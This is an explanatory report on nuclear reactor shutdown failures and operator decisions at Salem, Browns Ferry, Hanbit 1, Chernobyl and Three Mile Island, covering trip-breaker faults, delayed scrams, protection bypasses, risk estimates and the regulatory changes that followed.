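On February 22, operators were starting up Unit 1 and had reached 20% power when an electrical transfer failed. They lost equipment and some of their instruments, alarms went off across the panels, and the water level in the steam generators fell rapidly. After 20 to 30 seconds the shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the J-shaped handle off the switch and had to put it back before using the switch.

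By coincidence, the water level reached the setpoint for an automatic trip at almost the same time. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The manual trip succeeded about three seconds later, according to the company's account in the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983).

The crew had ordered a trip and the reactor had shut down, so nothing seemed wrong with the trip system. The company investigated the reasons for the manual trip and the related events, but missed that the breakers had failed. It then restarted the reactor.

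Three days later, at 12% power, a steam generator again ran low on water and both breakers again failed to open. This time the operators weren't already preparing to trip the reactor. They saw the trip alarm but didn't trust it, and first checked the plant's condition on other instruments. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis, says they tripped the reactor 25 seconds after the automatic signal, while the NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* says about 30 seconds. The operators took roughly another half hour to realize that the protection system had failed.

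An NRC team arrived the next day. No one had discovered the first failure until the team's questions led the company to look more closely at the computer printout from February 22. A 1983 conference paper, *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, describes the events as the first time an American commercial reactor had failed to scram automatically on a valid signal.

#### Why the breakers stuck

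The undervoltage devices had received the signal, but their latches were binding. Dircks lists dirt, wear, poor lubrication and corrosion among the possible causes, which probably acted together. Wear was the most likely single cause, and the lack of maintenance made it worse. The manual trips succeeded because the shunt coils still worked.

Salem's tests had missed the problem partly because the company operated the breakers every week using the shunt coil, which turned out to be sound, but tested each breaker's undervoltage device only once every two months. Vibration from opening and closing the breakers may also have nicked the latches, so the weekly exercise could have contributed to the damage.

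#### Were the operators at fault?

According to Dircks, the NRC concluded that the operators' response on February 22 was "prompt and fully satisfactory". It called their response time on February 25 reasonable, given the faults in their procedure and training.

The written procedure told operators to trip the reactor if the power stayed high or the rods failed to go in, so they had to check before acting on a trip alarm. They were also unsure whether one red light on the panel meant the system had sent a trip signal or a breaker had opened. The NRC at first thought the alarms had given operators enough information to recognize the failure immediately. It became more sympathetic after the tests with very brief signals showed that they had some reason to doubt the alarm.

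#### How close was it?

The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 for each event, or about 1 in 220 for the two together. These figures assume that both breakers fail and that there is a 10% chance the operators don't trip the reactor by hand. In all of the leading accident sequences, the operators fail to trip it.

The estimate may be too high for this event because the analysts used a general model that did not account for the low power, at which the plant might have needed less emergency cooling. The same breaker failure would have been much more dangerous at full power.

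### What changed after Salem

The NRC proposed a fine of $850,000 in May 1983 and imposed it in September. It fined the company for running the reactor without working trip breakers and for weaknesses in its quality program that had contributed to the breaker failures (NRC, *Imposition of Civil Penalty*, 1983). Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says in *Fission Stories #106* (2012) that it was the largest fine the agency had imposed up to then.

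Before Salem could restart, the NRC required a new rule that operators trip the reactor by hand, without first evaluating the rest of the plant, when the panels clearly showed that the protection system was sending a trip signal. The company proposed that operators look for both an alarm and matching lights on a status panel. Acting on the alarm alone would have been simpler, but operators would sometimes have tripped a reactor that no longer needed it. NRC staff thought this would be rare enough to be acceptable.

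The new procedure depended on the control panel and the operators' training. When NRC staff visited the control room in March, at least ten status lights seemed to have burned-out bulbs. The company had given operators about three hours of training and a written test that asked them to list the seven steps for tripping the reactor by hand. In a sample of five tests, one operator listed them all correctly. The NRC wanted operators to practice the steps in the control room before the restart.

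#### Generic Letter 83-28

In July 1983 the NRC extended the lessons to other plants through Generic Letter 83-28. The NRC's *Issue 75* describes the main requirements:

- After an unplanned shutdown, companies had to analyze what had happened and decide whether it was safe to restart. They needed records good enough to show whether the safety equipment had worked.
- They had to classify everything needed for a trip as safety-related, and test it after maintenance before putting it back into service.
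- Plants designed by Westinghouse and by Babcock & Wilcox had to connect the automatic trip signal to the shunt coil as well as the undervoltage coil.
- All plants had to test the different ways of tripping the reactor separately, while running.

The first of these addresses the problem on February 22, when a successful manual trip hid an automatic failure. The third gave the automatic system the route that had shut down the reactor on both days. This change seems to have worked. Using data from 1984 to 1995, Eide and colleagues estimated that the breakers account for less than 10% of the protection system's chance of failure, and they credit the new connection and better maintenance.

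The NRC could have acted sooner. It had sent plants bulletins about closely related breaker problems in 1977 and 1979, and a circular in 1981. Its response to Salem included checking more promptly what companies did about such warnings.

#### The ATWS rule

In an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS, the plant has a disturbance that its designers expected to happen from time to time, and the automatic trip fails. Lochbaum quotes the NRC's independent advisory committee warning about such events in 1969 and 1970. The industry argued that the changes the committee wanted were expensive and unnecessary.

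In June 1984, the NRC adopted *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, a rule under which every pressurized water reactor must have extra equipment that differs from the reactor trip system at every stage from the sensor's output to the final device. This equipment starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and shuts down the turbine, but it doesn't insert the rods. It is meant to keep the reactor's temperature and pressure low enough to give the crew time to stop the chain reaction another way.

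Raughley and Lanik later reviewed the rule for the NRC and concluded that it had reduced the risk. The rule also reflects the fact that adding copies of the same equipment gives limited protection, because one flaw can disable them all.

### Browns Ferry, June 1980

Operators can't compensate for rods that won't move. On June 28, 1980, a crew at Browns Ferry Unit 3, a boiling water reactor in Alabama, scrammed the reactor by hand as part of a routine shutdown. The NRC's *Failure of 76 of 185 Control Rods to Fully Insert* (1980) reports that 76 rods, all on the east side of the core, stopped before they were fully inserted.

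In this design, water pressure drives the rods up into the core and pushes other water out of the drives into pipes called the scram discharge volume. The NRC's *BWR Scram Discharge Volume Systems* explains that these pipes must have enough room for all of that water. At Browns Ferry, the pipes on one side already held water and had too little room left. The crew drained them briefly and scrammed again, but 59 rods still stopped partway. According to Lochbaum's *Fission Stories #107*, the shutdown took about 15 minutes.

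The reactor had been at only about 30% power, and nothing else required a rapid shutdown, but in an emergency the delay could have been serious. An automatic trip would have met the same blockage because it sends water into the same pipes. The operators, however, could see that rods were stuck, drain the pipes and try again. Lochbaum also notes that the government's main study of reactor risk in the 1970s had put the odds of blocked discharge piping interfering with a shutdown at less than 1 in 10 million.

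### How much safety does the operator add?

Some made-up numbers show why independence matters so much. Suppose that the automatic trip fails once in 100,000 demands, and that an operator fails to step in once in 100 times. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, both happen together once in 10 million demands:

$$0.00001 \times 0.01 = 0.0000001$$

Now suppose that in a tenth of the automatic failures, the same cause also blinds the operator, perhaps by disabling the sensors that feed the control room displays. The operator is then certain to fail in those cases and has the usual 1% chance of failing in the rest:

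$$0.00001 \times (0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.01) = 0.00000109$$

The combined risk is now about 1 in 900,000, or eleven times higher, even though the operator is just as skilled as before.

Eide and colleagues' estimates for Westinghouse plants follow a similar pattern. They assumed that operators fail to trip the reactor 1% of the time if the trip signals show in the control room, and 50% of the time if most of the signals are missing. The table gives estimated failures per million demands, broken down by the part of the system that fails. The published figures are rounded, so the first column doesn't add up exactly.

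| Part that fails | Automatic trip alone | With operators as backup |
|---|---|---|
| Logic trains | 13 | 0.13 |
| Sensor channels | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Trip breakers | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Control rods | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Whole system | 22 | 5.5 |

Operators almost eliminate the risk from the logic trains, because the alarms still work and the manual switch bypasses the faulty cards. They halve the risk from the sensor channels, because the faults that stop the automatic trip can also keep the alarms from sounding. They don't reduce the risk from jammed breakers or stuck rods. Overall, operators who would succeed 99% of the time with a working panel reduce the system's failures by only about 75%.

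Better operators wouldn't lower the total much. The NRC's analysis of Salem assumed that operators fail 10% of the time, while the lower figure in Eide and colleagues' study is 1%. Using 10% instead of 1% raises the total only from 5.5 to about 6.7 failures per million. Most of the remaining risk comes from faults that hide the problem from the operator or disable equipment that the manual trip also needs.

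Nobody has measured how often operators fail in these situations, so the 1%, 10% and 50% figures are analysts' assumptions. Operators succeeded in two real cases at Salem, both at low power, but two cases are too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 10% one. Direct evidence about the automatic system is also thin. Westinghouse plants had 1,845 unplanned trips from 1984 to 1995 without a complete failure of the protection system. That is far too few trips to confirm an estimate of 22 failures per million, so the study based its estimate on the records of individual parts.

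Estimates for other designs suggest that the value of an operator varies greatly from plant to plant. The NRC gives figures for two Babcock & Wilcox designs. At Oconee, in South Carolina, taking operators into account lowers the estimate from 0.78 failures per million demands to 0.0087, a factor of 90. At Davis-Besse, in Ohio, it lowers the estimate from 1.6 to 0.84, a reduction of slightly less than half.

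## When have operators been slow to shut a reactor down?

Operators can keep a reactor running long after a fault without being slow to shut it down. On the evening of October 29, 2012, the turbine and generator stopped at Wolsong 1, a reactor in South Korea, after an operator pulled out the wrong piece of electrical equipment. The crew held the reactor at 60% power and shut it down by hand about 23 hours later so workers could repair the generator. The case comes from *인적오류사건 분석을 통한 인적오류 저감 방안 고찰* (심, 2021), a master's thesis on human error at Korean plants that draws on the country's official event database. Nothing in the thesis's account suggests that the crew had to stop the reactor sooner.

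Operators are late only if a rule or the plant's condition already required a shutdown. At another Korean reactor, Hanbit 1, a written rule required an immediate shutdown on the morning of May 10, 2019, but operators did not shut the reactor down until that night.

### Hanbit 1: what the crew saw

Hanbit 1 is a pressurized water reactor of just under 1,000 megawatts, owned by Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP). In May 2019 it had recently received approval to restart after maintenance that began in 2018. Staff were measuring the "worth" of the control rods, or how strongly each group of rods holds down the chain reaction. They do this at very low power, and the technical specifications capped power at 5%.

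METIS's *CBRN event in Korea, Republic of on Fri 10th May 2019* (2019) gives the fullest sequence of events. METIS is a monitoring service that collates other people's reports without vouching for them, but the time and peak power it lists match those in the thesis.

The trouble began when an operator misunderstood how to move the rods and left one out of step with its group. While staff worked on that problem, a rod assembly stuck for a time, because its latch had jammed or deposits had built up on it. Then someone withdrew a group of rods too far. At 10:31 a.m. the power rose rapidly to a peak of 18.06%, more than three times the limit.

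According to 심, the withdrawal happened because staff didn't follow the procedure for a misaligned rod and the reactor operator miscalculated the reactivity.

The surge sent more heat to the steam generators, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water, and the water level in them rose above its upper limit. That shut off the main water supply and, at 10:32, started backup pumps. Within about a minute, the crew had a power reading far above the limit, a rod that had recently stuck, and safety equipment starting automatically.

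The Hanbit crew had no automatic trip to enforce the 5% limit. It was set in the technical specifications, so the shutdown depended on the crew knowing the rule and enforcing it. During a similar test at Shin-Kori 1 in January 2011, staff forgot to set a bypass that the test called for. When they inserted a group of rods, the protection system calculated that the fuel was too close to overheating and tripped the reactor without anyone having to decide.

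### What the rule required, and what the operator did

The technical specifications required the crew to shut the reactor down immediately by opening the trip breakers. According to METIS, the operator recognized that something was wrong but drove the rods back in at once instead of opening the breakers, and power fell to zero.

The operator at Hanbit acted quickly and brought the power down. News coverage tends to obscure this. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, and Dalton (2019), in *Hanbit-1 Shutdown / South Korea Says It Has Expanded Investigation*, both report that almost 12 hours passed before the unit came off line. Neither mentions the fall in power, so a reader could easily think the reactor ran at 18% until nightfall.

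Driving the rods in was still a poor substitute for a trip. While the breakers stayed closed, the drives had power, and the staff could have pulled the rods out again. They had just miscalculated the core's reactivity, a rod had stuck, and they did not yet know why either had happened. A trip would have prevented them from withdrawing the rods until somebody deliberately reset the breakers.

The argument for the rule is therefore stronger than the argument that the reactor was in danger all day. A limit like this has to work even when a crew doesn't understand its situation, and exceeding the limit is good evidence that the crew lacks that understanding.

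### Who decided, and what ended the delay

By May 20, the regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, had obtained testimony that the person moving the rods during the test did not hold an operator's license. Korean law allows an unlicensed person to do this work if a licensed supervisor oversees it. The head of power generation held such a license and was responsible for supervising the test, but the commission found evidence that this person had not given adequate instructions or oversight.

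Keeping licensed people at the controls can help prevent both a power surge and a late shutdown, but only if those people watch what happens there. At Hanbit, one license holder was nominally in charge and another had done the faulty calculation.

Experts from the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, which gives the regulator technical support, arrived that afternoon and told KHNP that the reactor was not complying with its operations manual. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company shut it down only on their orders. METIS describes the step simply as a manual shutdown for inspection and investigation.

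METIS puts the shutdown about 11 hours after the surge, and the regulator put it at almost 12. Either way, it came between roughly 9:30 and 10:30 at night, hours after the experts reached the plant. Neither account explains the delay after they arrived. There was less reason to hurry by then, because the power had been down since morning, but the rule required a shutdown "immediately" and made no exception for a surge that had ended.

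### How dangerous was it?

No one has shown that the incident caused serious physical harm. METIS reports no adverse effect on the plant's safety, no exposure of workers and no release of radioactive material. In May 2019 the regulator said there had been no leak inside or outside the facility, but it wanted to check the fuel because the heat output had risen so suddenly.

The regulator nevertheless treated the event as serious. Kim (2024), in *Reinterpretation of Behavior for Non-compliance with Procedures*, studied 11 events at Korean plants and lists Hanbit 1 among those whose official severity rating went up because of weak safety culture. Korean regulators can raise a rating on this ground when staff break procedures without approval, human errors accumulate, or the company neglects its quality assurance process. They can do so even if the core is undamaged.

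These two judgments don't really conflict. The surge was brief and did no known harm, but the regulator was worried that control room staff could exceed a limit threefold, respond with a partial measure and carry on for the rest of the day without anyone insisting on the required one. The same habits might have led to a much worse outcome if the rods could not have corrected the fault.

### What changed afterwards

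The commission opened a special investigation on May 16, six days after the event, and said on May 20 that it had found violations of the Nuclear Safety Act. It suspended operation of the reactor and assigned special judicial police officers to the case. Dalton reports that this was the first time Korea had used such officers to investigate a reactor since commercial nuclear power began there in 1978. The commission also planned to monitor the plant's equipment and the company's safety culture until July 20.

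The two possible offenses were failing to comply with the operations manual, which violates Article 26 of the act, and letting an unlicensed person operate the reactor without proper supervision, which violates Article 84. The second carries up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 10 million won, about $8,400 at the time. KHNP itself could also face criminal liability.

In June the commission and the institute issued an interim report that blamed human error. According to Korean press accounts that Dalton (2019) cites in *Hanbit-1 Incident / South Korea's Regulator Says Human Error Was To Blame*, the report found that staff had miscalculated the reactor's power, mishandled the rods, and failed to hold a meeting before the test. The official findings that 심 summarizes also include poor working practices, too little caution in an abnormal situation, and a failure to learn from earlier events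 in which safety culture had been at fault.

Hanbit 1 later returned to service. It stopped operating on December 22, 2025, when its licensed life ran out, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nuclear Safety Commission Approves Saeul Nuclear Power Plant Unit 3 Operation*.

### "Hadn't known"

KHNP said the delay happened because its staff "hadn't known" they had to shut the reactor down immediately once its output passed the limit. Police officers were assigned to the case, so the company had an obvious reason to say its staff didn't know the rule rather than that they had knowingly broken it. The explanation was still embarrassing, because the limit was central to the test the staff were running.

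The investigation's findings largely support it. METIS attributes the failure to the staff not sufficiently understanding the technical specification that applied during the test, and to their skipping the pre-job meeting when the shift changed. 심 also points to the handover. The procedure required the incoming crew to repeat the meeting, which covers the job's main steps, each person's role and the likely errors. A crew that takes over halfway through an unusual test without this meeting may know how to run the reactor but not which limits apply during the test.

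Kim, who works at the institute whose experts ended the delay, sorted individual actions in the 11 events by whether the rule was sound, whether the person followed it and what the person stood to gain. Two people's actions at Hanbit didn't fit any of the categories. A manager responsible for the reactor core departed from a faulty procedure for what Kim took to be personal ends, and the reactor operator departed from one by mistake.

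Kim counted a procedure as faulty if it contained even one error, and the analysis doesn't connect either action to the missed shutdown. Still, it suggests that the written instructions were part of the problem, and that what at least one person at Hanbit did may not have been an honest mistake.

### Do operators break rules that they know?

Kim examined 72 actions across all 11 events and classed 53 of them (74%) as violations of a sound rule by someone who misjudged the risk and wanted to reach a goal with less effort. If this classification is right, corner-cutting is the main problem, and a much larger one than ignorance.

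The figure is less reliable than it looks. When Kim could find no outside influence on a person's behavior, Kim assumed by default that the person had a personal goal, so a lack of evidence about motive was treated as evidence of a bad motive. Kim also chose events that involved human error or had their rating raised for weak safety culture, so the sample was almost certain to include broken rules.

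The term "violation" can be harsh, as one of the events shows. At Wolsong 3 in June 2018, with the reactor already shut down, a field operator went to check a valve, found a similar-looking one with no nameplate, and reported it as closed. The reactor operator expected the valve to be open and ordered it opened. It was a drain valve, and reactor coolant leaked out. Kim divided the episode into six actions and classed all six as effort-saving violations, despite also finding that the valve had no label or lock and that field operators had too little hands-on training.

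Still, both people at Wolsong had been taught to stop when unsure, and neither needed permission to do so. The missing nameplate was a clear reason for doubt, but they carried on because the situation seemed ordinary enough. 심 reviewed 19 human-error events from 2010 to 2019 and found three failures to use the "stop when unsure" technique, all by operators.

Experience may help less than one would hope. Kim describes a simulator study by Park and Jung of 24 Korean operators carrying out emergency procedures. Operators with 10 to 13 years on the job departed from the procedures more than any other group. With only 24 people split into several groups, the result could be due to chance. But it fits the guidance that Korean plants use to analyze errors, according to which overconfidence tends to set in after seven to nine years.

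### Which causes of delay can authority cure?

The shutdown at Hanbit was delayed because the crew didn't know that the technical specifications required them to trip the reactor. They didn't need anyone's permission, so giving them more authority would have changed nothing. Criminal law backed the written duty, but the threat of a penalty couldn't influence staff who were unaware of the rule.

A proper handover might have helped by telling the new crew about the 5% limit and what exceeding it required. An automatic trip set just above the test limit might also have helped, because the crew would not have needed to remember the limit. 심 favors training with more practice and less classroom theory, though the thesis notes that Korean plants lack the instructors and the time for it. The training has to cover the exact action as well as the threshold, because an operator who knows only that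 18% is too high will naturally lower the power instead of shutting the reactor down.

Operators who doubt their instruments need a rule telling them which indications to believe. Salem's operators needed one in February 1983, when they hesitated over a trip alarm they had the authority to act on. Authority helps a little, since it lets operators act before the doubt is settled, but people who can act on weak evidence often prefer to wait for better evidence.

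Operators can also trust an indication too much. In March 2018, with Hanbit 2 at full power, a circuit breaker failed to open while the crew was switching between two cooling machines, and the fault lowered the voltage on part of the plant's electrical system. The crew repeatedly tried to restore power before anyone had cleared the fault, and the fault current returned each time. Eventually other breakers opened and an emergency diesel generator started. Kim found that the crew had misunderstood the equipment and that a control switch did not show its true state. The event shows how strongly a crew can be drawn to restoring what it has lost while the cause of the loss remains, although it did not involve a late scram.

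When operators are slow to scram, outsiders tend to suspect first that they hoped to keep the reactor running. Hanbit 1 was returning to service after a long outage, and tripping it would have interrupted the test. But investigators did not officially find that anyone kept the breakers closed for the sake of the schedule. 심 lists time pressure among the recurring influences on operators' errors across the 19 Korean events. Where time pressure is the cause, authority alone is a weak remedy, because the operator who has the power to stop also wants to finish. A duty to scram at a specified instrument reading does more, because the decision then doesn't depend on what the operator wants.

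Clear authority to scram works best against delays caused by waiting for experts. If a crew believes the reactor should stop but waits for someone more senior to agree, a clear statement that no agreement is needed removes the obstacle. Experts ended the delay at Hanbit, but the record doesn't show that the staff were waiting for them. The crew had been unaware of the rule since morning, and the experts told them about it.

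### What the record leaves out

The fairest way to judge the Hanbit crew is by what they had in front of them at 10:31. They already had the limit, the reading and the required action, and they were wrong not to trip the reactor. In hindsight, knowing that the power stopped at 18% and fell back makes the missed trip look like a formality, while knowing about the unlicensed operator and the police makes the whole crew look reckless.

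It is much harder to say how common such delays are. Hanbit 1 is the only one of the 19 human-error events in 심 in which staff failed to carry out a required shutdown. In five of the others, the protection system tripped the reactor, so those events don't show whether the crew would have done it. The 19 come from a list of 124 failures and shutdowns over ten years, which can include a missed shutdown only if somebody noticed it, as the outside experts did at Hanbit. A crew that briefly exceeded a limit, brought the power back down and told nobody would not appear on the list.

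Good decisions are even easier to miss. In April 2013 the crew at Kori 4 was raising power when an alarm indicated metal knocking about inside a steam generator. They shut the reactor down by hand to investigate. Workers later recovered a button-shaped magnet, which had probably held up a lamp during maintenance two years earlier. The shutdown was a sound response to an ambiguous alarm, but the event is on the list because the crew then cooled the plant too fast and set off the emergency water injection by mistake.

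## When have people blocked or overridden a reactor's protection?

The crew at Hanbit 1 left the reactor's protection in working order but didn't use it. At Chernobyl in 1986 and Three Mile Island in 1979, operators switched off or cut back some of the equipment that protected their reactors. Some investigators blamed both accidents mainly on the operators. Others found that much of what the operators did followed their procedures or training, and that at Chernobyl the scram probably helped destroy the reactor.

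### The test at Chernobyl

Chernobyl Unit 4, in Soviet Ukraine, was an RBMK, a reactor in which water boils in tubes running through a large stack of graphite. The main official reconstruction is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. It combines the conclusions of the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group with the 1991 report of a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg.

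The crew was testing a backup source of electricity. When a plant loses outside power, its turbine keeps spinning for a while without steam, and the RBMK's designers wanted to use that energy to run pumps. In a 1982 trial at Unit 3, the turbine had failed to supply suitable current for long enough. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without its own test.

Operators began lowering the reactor's power soon after 1 a.m. on April 25, 1986. At 2 p.m. the controller of the Kiev power grid asked them to postpone the test, so they held the reactor at about half power until 11:10 p.m. At 12:28 a.m. on April 26, as they switched from one automatic power controller to another, the reactor's output dropped to about 30 megawatts of heat, roughly 1 percent of full power.

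Recovering from that was difficult because xenon-135, a fission product that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up after a reactor's power falls. To overcome it, the operators pulled nearly all the control rods out of the core, but they could raise the power only to 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test even though the plan called for at least 700.

### Which blocks broke the rules?

Chernobyl's operators could disable some protective functions by connecting wires between terminals, and the procedures allowed this in some circumstances. They changed four protective functions before the test.

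| Protection | What the crew did | Did it break the rules? | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Disconnected it at 2 p.m. on April 25 | Disputed | None |
| Reactor trip when both turbines stop | Blocked it at 12:43 a.m. on April 26 | No; the procedures required this at low power | Leaving it on probably wouldn't have saved the reactor |
| Reactor trip on low water in the steam drums | Left the setpoint at −1,100 mm instead of −600 mm | Yes | None |
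| Turbine shutdown on low steam pressure | Lowered the setpoint slightly | No | None |

The dispute over the emergency cooling arose because the plant's own documents conflicted. One allowed the system's automatic start to be switched off with the chief engineer's approval, which was given for the test. Another required the system to be ready for use. The IAEA's advisory group accepted the approval, while Shteynberg's commission counted the disconnection as a violation. The advisory group still criticized the crew for running the reactor at half power for about 11 hours without emergency cooling, which the test didn't require.

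The crew kept active the two automatic trips that mattered most in a runaway, one for high power and one for power rising too fast. Both trip signals came on during the accident, three seconds after an operator started a scram by hand.

A more serious violation involved a written limit that no automatic trip enforced. The "operating reactivity margin" is the neutron absorption that the control rods still provide in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of rods. If it fell to 15, the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately. On the morning of April 25, the plant's computer calculated a margin of 13.2, and the crew kept the reactor running. They had some reason to distrust the figure, because the program had left out 12 rods. Engineers calculated after the accident that the margin was about 8 just before the test the next night.

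The operators probably didn't know that second figure. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 meters from the control panel and took 10 to 15 minutes to do it. The operators had also learned to treat the limit as a way of keeping power evenly spread across a very large core, and nobody had told them that it also determined whether a scram would work.

### How the scram could add power

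An RBMK control rod had a neutron-absorbing section with a length of graphite hanging below it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. When the rod was withdrawn, the graphite kept water out of most of the channel, so the rod made a bigger difference when it went back in. But the core was 7 meters tall and the graphite only about 4.5 meters long. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water both above and below it.

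The likely sequence was as follows:

1. At 1:23:40 a.m., 36 seconds after the test began, an operator pressed the manual scram button. Nearly all the rods started down from the top together, at about 0.4 meters per second.
2. In each channel, the graphite moved into the bottom 1.25 meters and pushed the water out. This took about three seconds. The bottom of the core lost some of its absorption, and power there rose.
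3. The absorbing sections entered at the top, where power fell. That did little to restrain the bottom, because xenon in the middle had left the two halves of the core running almost independently.
4. The extra heat boiled more water, which was already close to boiling. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power rose further and made more steam.
5. Fuel broke apart and burst some of the tubes. The pressure lifted the reactor's heavy cover plate and jammed the rods about halfway in.

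The fourth step was so violent because power can multiply in a fraction of a second once a chain reaction no longer needs delayed neutrons to grow. These neutrons are a small share, called β, of those from fission, and their delay normally keeps changes in power slow enough to control. The reaction can grow without them when reactivity exceeds the critical level by more than β. Calculations after the accident showed that replacing all the water in an RBMK core with steam could add four to five times β. The designers had expected the effect to reach about twice β and then reverse, so that the reactor would shut itself down.

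The effect of a scram depended heavily on how many rods were already partway in. Shteynberg's commission cited calculations showing that with a margin of about 30 rods, a scram reduced reactivity strongly from the start. With 15, the legal minimum, it removed less than β in the first six seconds, so even a crew that obeyed the limit had weak protection. With 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

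### Did the button destroy the reactor?

Shteynberg's commission thought so. It found no reading before the scram that required anyone to act, and it could not establish why the operator pressed the button. The IAEA's advisory group concluded more cautiously that the rods were probably a decisive factor, but that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge. The institute that designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have damaged the fuel and suggested other causes, such as failing pumps.

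The calculations can't settle this completely, because their results depend heavily on how power was distributed in the core beforehand. In one model, varying that distribution by 20 percent changed the calculated power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times its initial level. The rods are still the most likely explanation, because when the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data, only the effect of the rods fitted.

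Shteynberg's commission also thought that from about 12:30 a.m. the crew could not have scrammed the reactor without damaging the core, though it wanted further studies to confirm this. If so, shutting down late to obey the 15-rod rule might have caused the same accident. A crew could even have reached this point without breaking the rules, because the margin could have fallen below 15 within about an hour after an automatic power reduction from full power. Any shutdown then might have had a similar result.

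Engineers had discovered the rod effect in late 1983, during the start-up of Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4. The chief design engineer told the plants that operators would be allowed to fully withdraw no more than 150 rods (Chernobyl 4 had 211), but nobody added this limit to the operating procedures.

### The 1986 account and the revision

Soviet officials gave their first full explanation in Vienna in August 1986. *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986) blamed an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. The officials admitted some of the reactor's faults, as the Los Angeles Times headline *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* indicates. But they left out the rod effect, and the IAEA's advisory group relied on their evidence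 in its own report that September.

In 1992, the group withdrew several criticisms of the crew. It had written that the rules forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. It had also written that the blocked two-turbine trip would have saved the reactor. It later thought this trip might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier, because it would have inserted the same rods into the core.

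It did not clear the operators. They had broken the margin rule, and when they couldn't reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot. The group wrote that the operators "did not stop and think". That criticism holds even though a scram at that moment might have been dangerous, because the crew didn't know about the danger and carried on for other reasons.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, who went to prison over the accident, disputed parts of the revised account too. In Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he rejected the claim that heavy pumping had made the water boil from the very bottom of the core. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but Shteynberg's commission had also concluded that the extra pumps, if anything, held the runaway back.

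### Three Mile Island: a successful scram

The scram worked at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. According to Physics Today, the turbine shut down and the reactor scrammed automatically about eight seconds later, after its pressure had risen by more than 200 psi. That left only decay heat, which the plant had equipment to remove.

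A relief valve had opened to lower the pressure, as designed, but then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a light on the panel misled the operators. The light showed that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started the emergency injection pumps, which delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the cooling system's pressure. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), Kemeny explained that operators learned to treat a high level there as a sign that the reactor had enough water.

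The sign was wrong that morning because the open valve was at the top of the pressurizer, so water rose toward the leak while the rest of the system was losing water. The operators feared that the system was "going solid", or filling completely with water. This is hazardous because, without a cushion of steam, a small change in temperature can cause a large change in pressure.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Instead, the cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. Only 13 to 17 of the millions of curies of radioactive iodine in the plant reached the environment, but the commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $1.86 billion.

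#### An error with a history

The operators made their mistake in good faith, and others had made it before them. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and operators interfered with the injection pumps. Nothing serious followed because the reactor was at only 9 percent power and somebody closed a second valve after about 20 minutes.

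Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged the company to send operators clear instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had also identified the problem. None of these warnings resulted in operators receiving new instructions.

Kemeny's commission accepted that the Three Mile Island accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on. But it did not blame operator error alone, because the operators' training was poor and the written procedures could be read as instructions to do what they did. More than 100 alarms sounded early on, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

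Regulators had also assumed that operators could only help. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that the operator had generally been seen as "a force for good". Safety analysts therefore thought they were being cautious when they assumed that operators would do nothing to help. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, pointed out in a separate statement on its findings that this left out the possibility that operators would turn the protection down.

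### Making bypasses visible and harder to use

Plants can't ban bypasses altogether, because technicians need them for testing and some trips make no sense in certain conditions. For instance, a reactor can't start up with its turbines idle if a trip shuts it down whenever both are stopped.

American rules therefore require the control room to show when protection is out of service. The NRC's *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (1984), a letter to the owner of the River Bend plant in Louisiana, traces the requirement to an engineering standard, IEEE 279. The NRC's *Criteria for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* explains that federal regulations incorporate that standard. After Three Mile Island, the NRC added a requirement for automatic indication, so that nobody has to remember to switch on a light.

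Such a display is most useful to people who didn't create the bypass. At Three Mile Island, blocked emergency water lines let the steam generators boil dry within two minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. A clear warning beforehand could have prevented that. A warning about the injection pumps would not have helped, because the operators knew they had turned those down.

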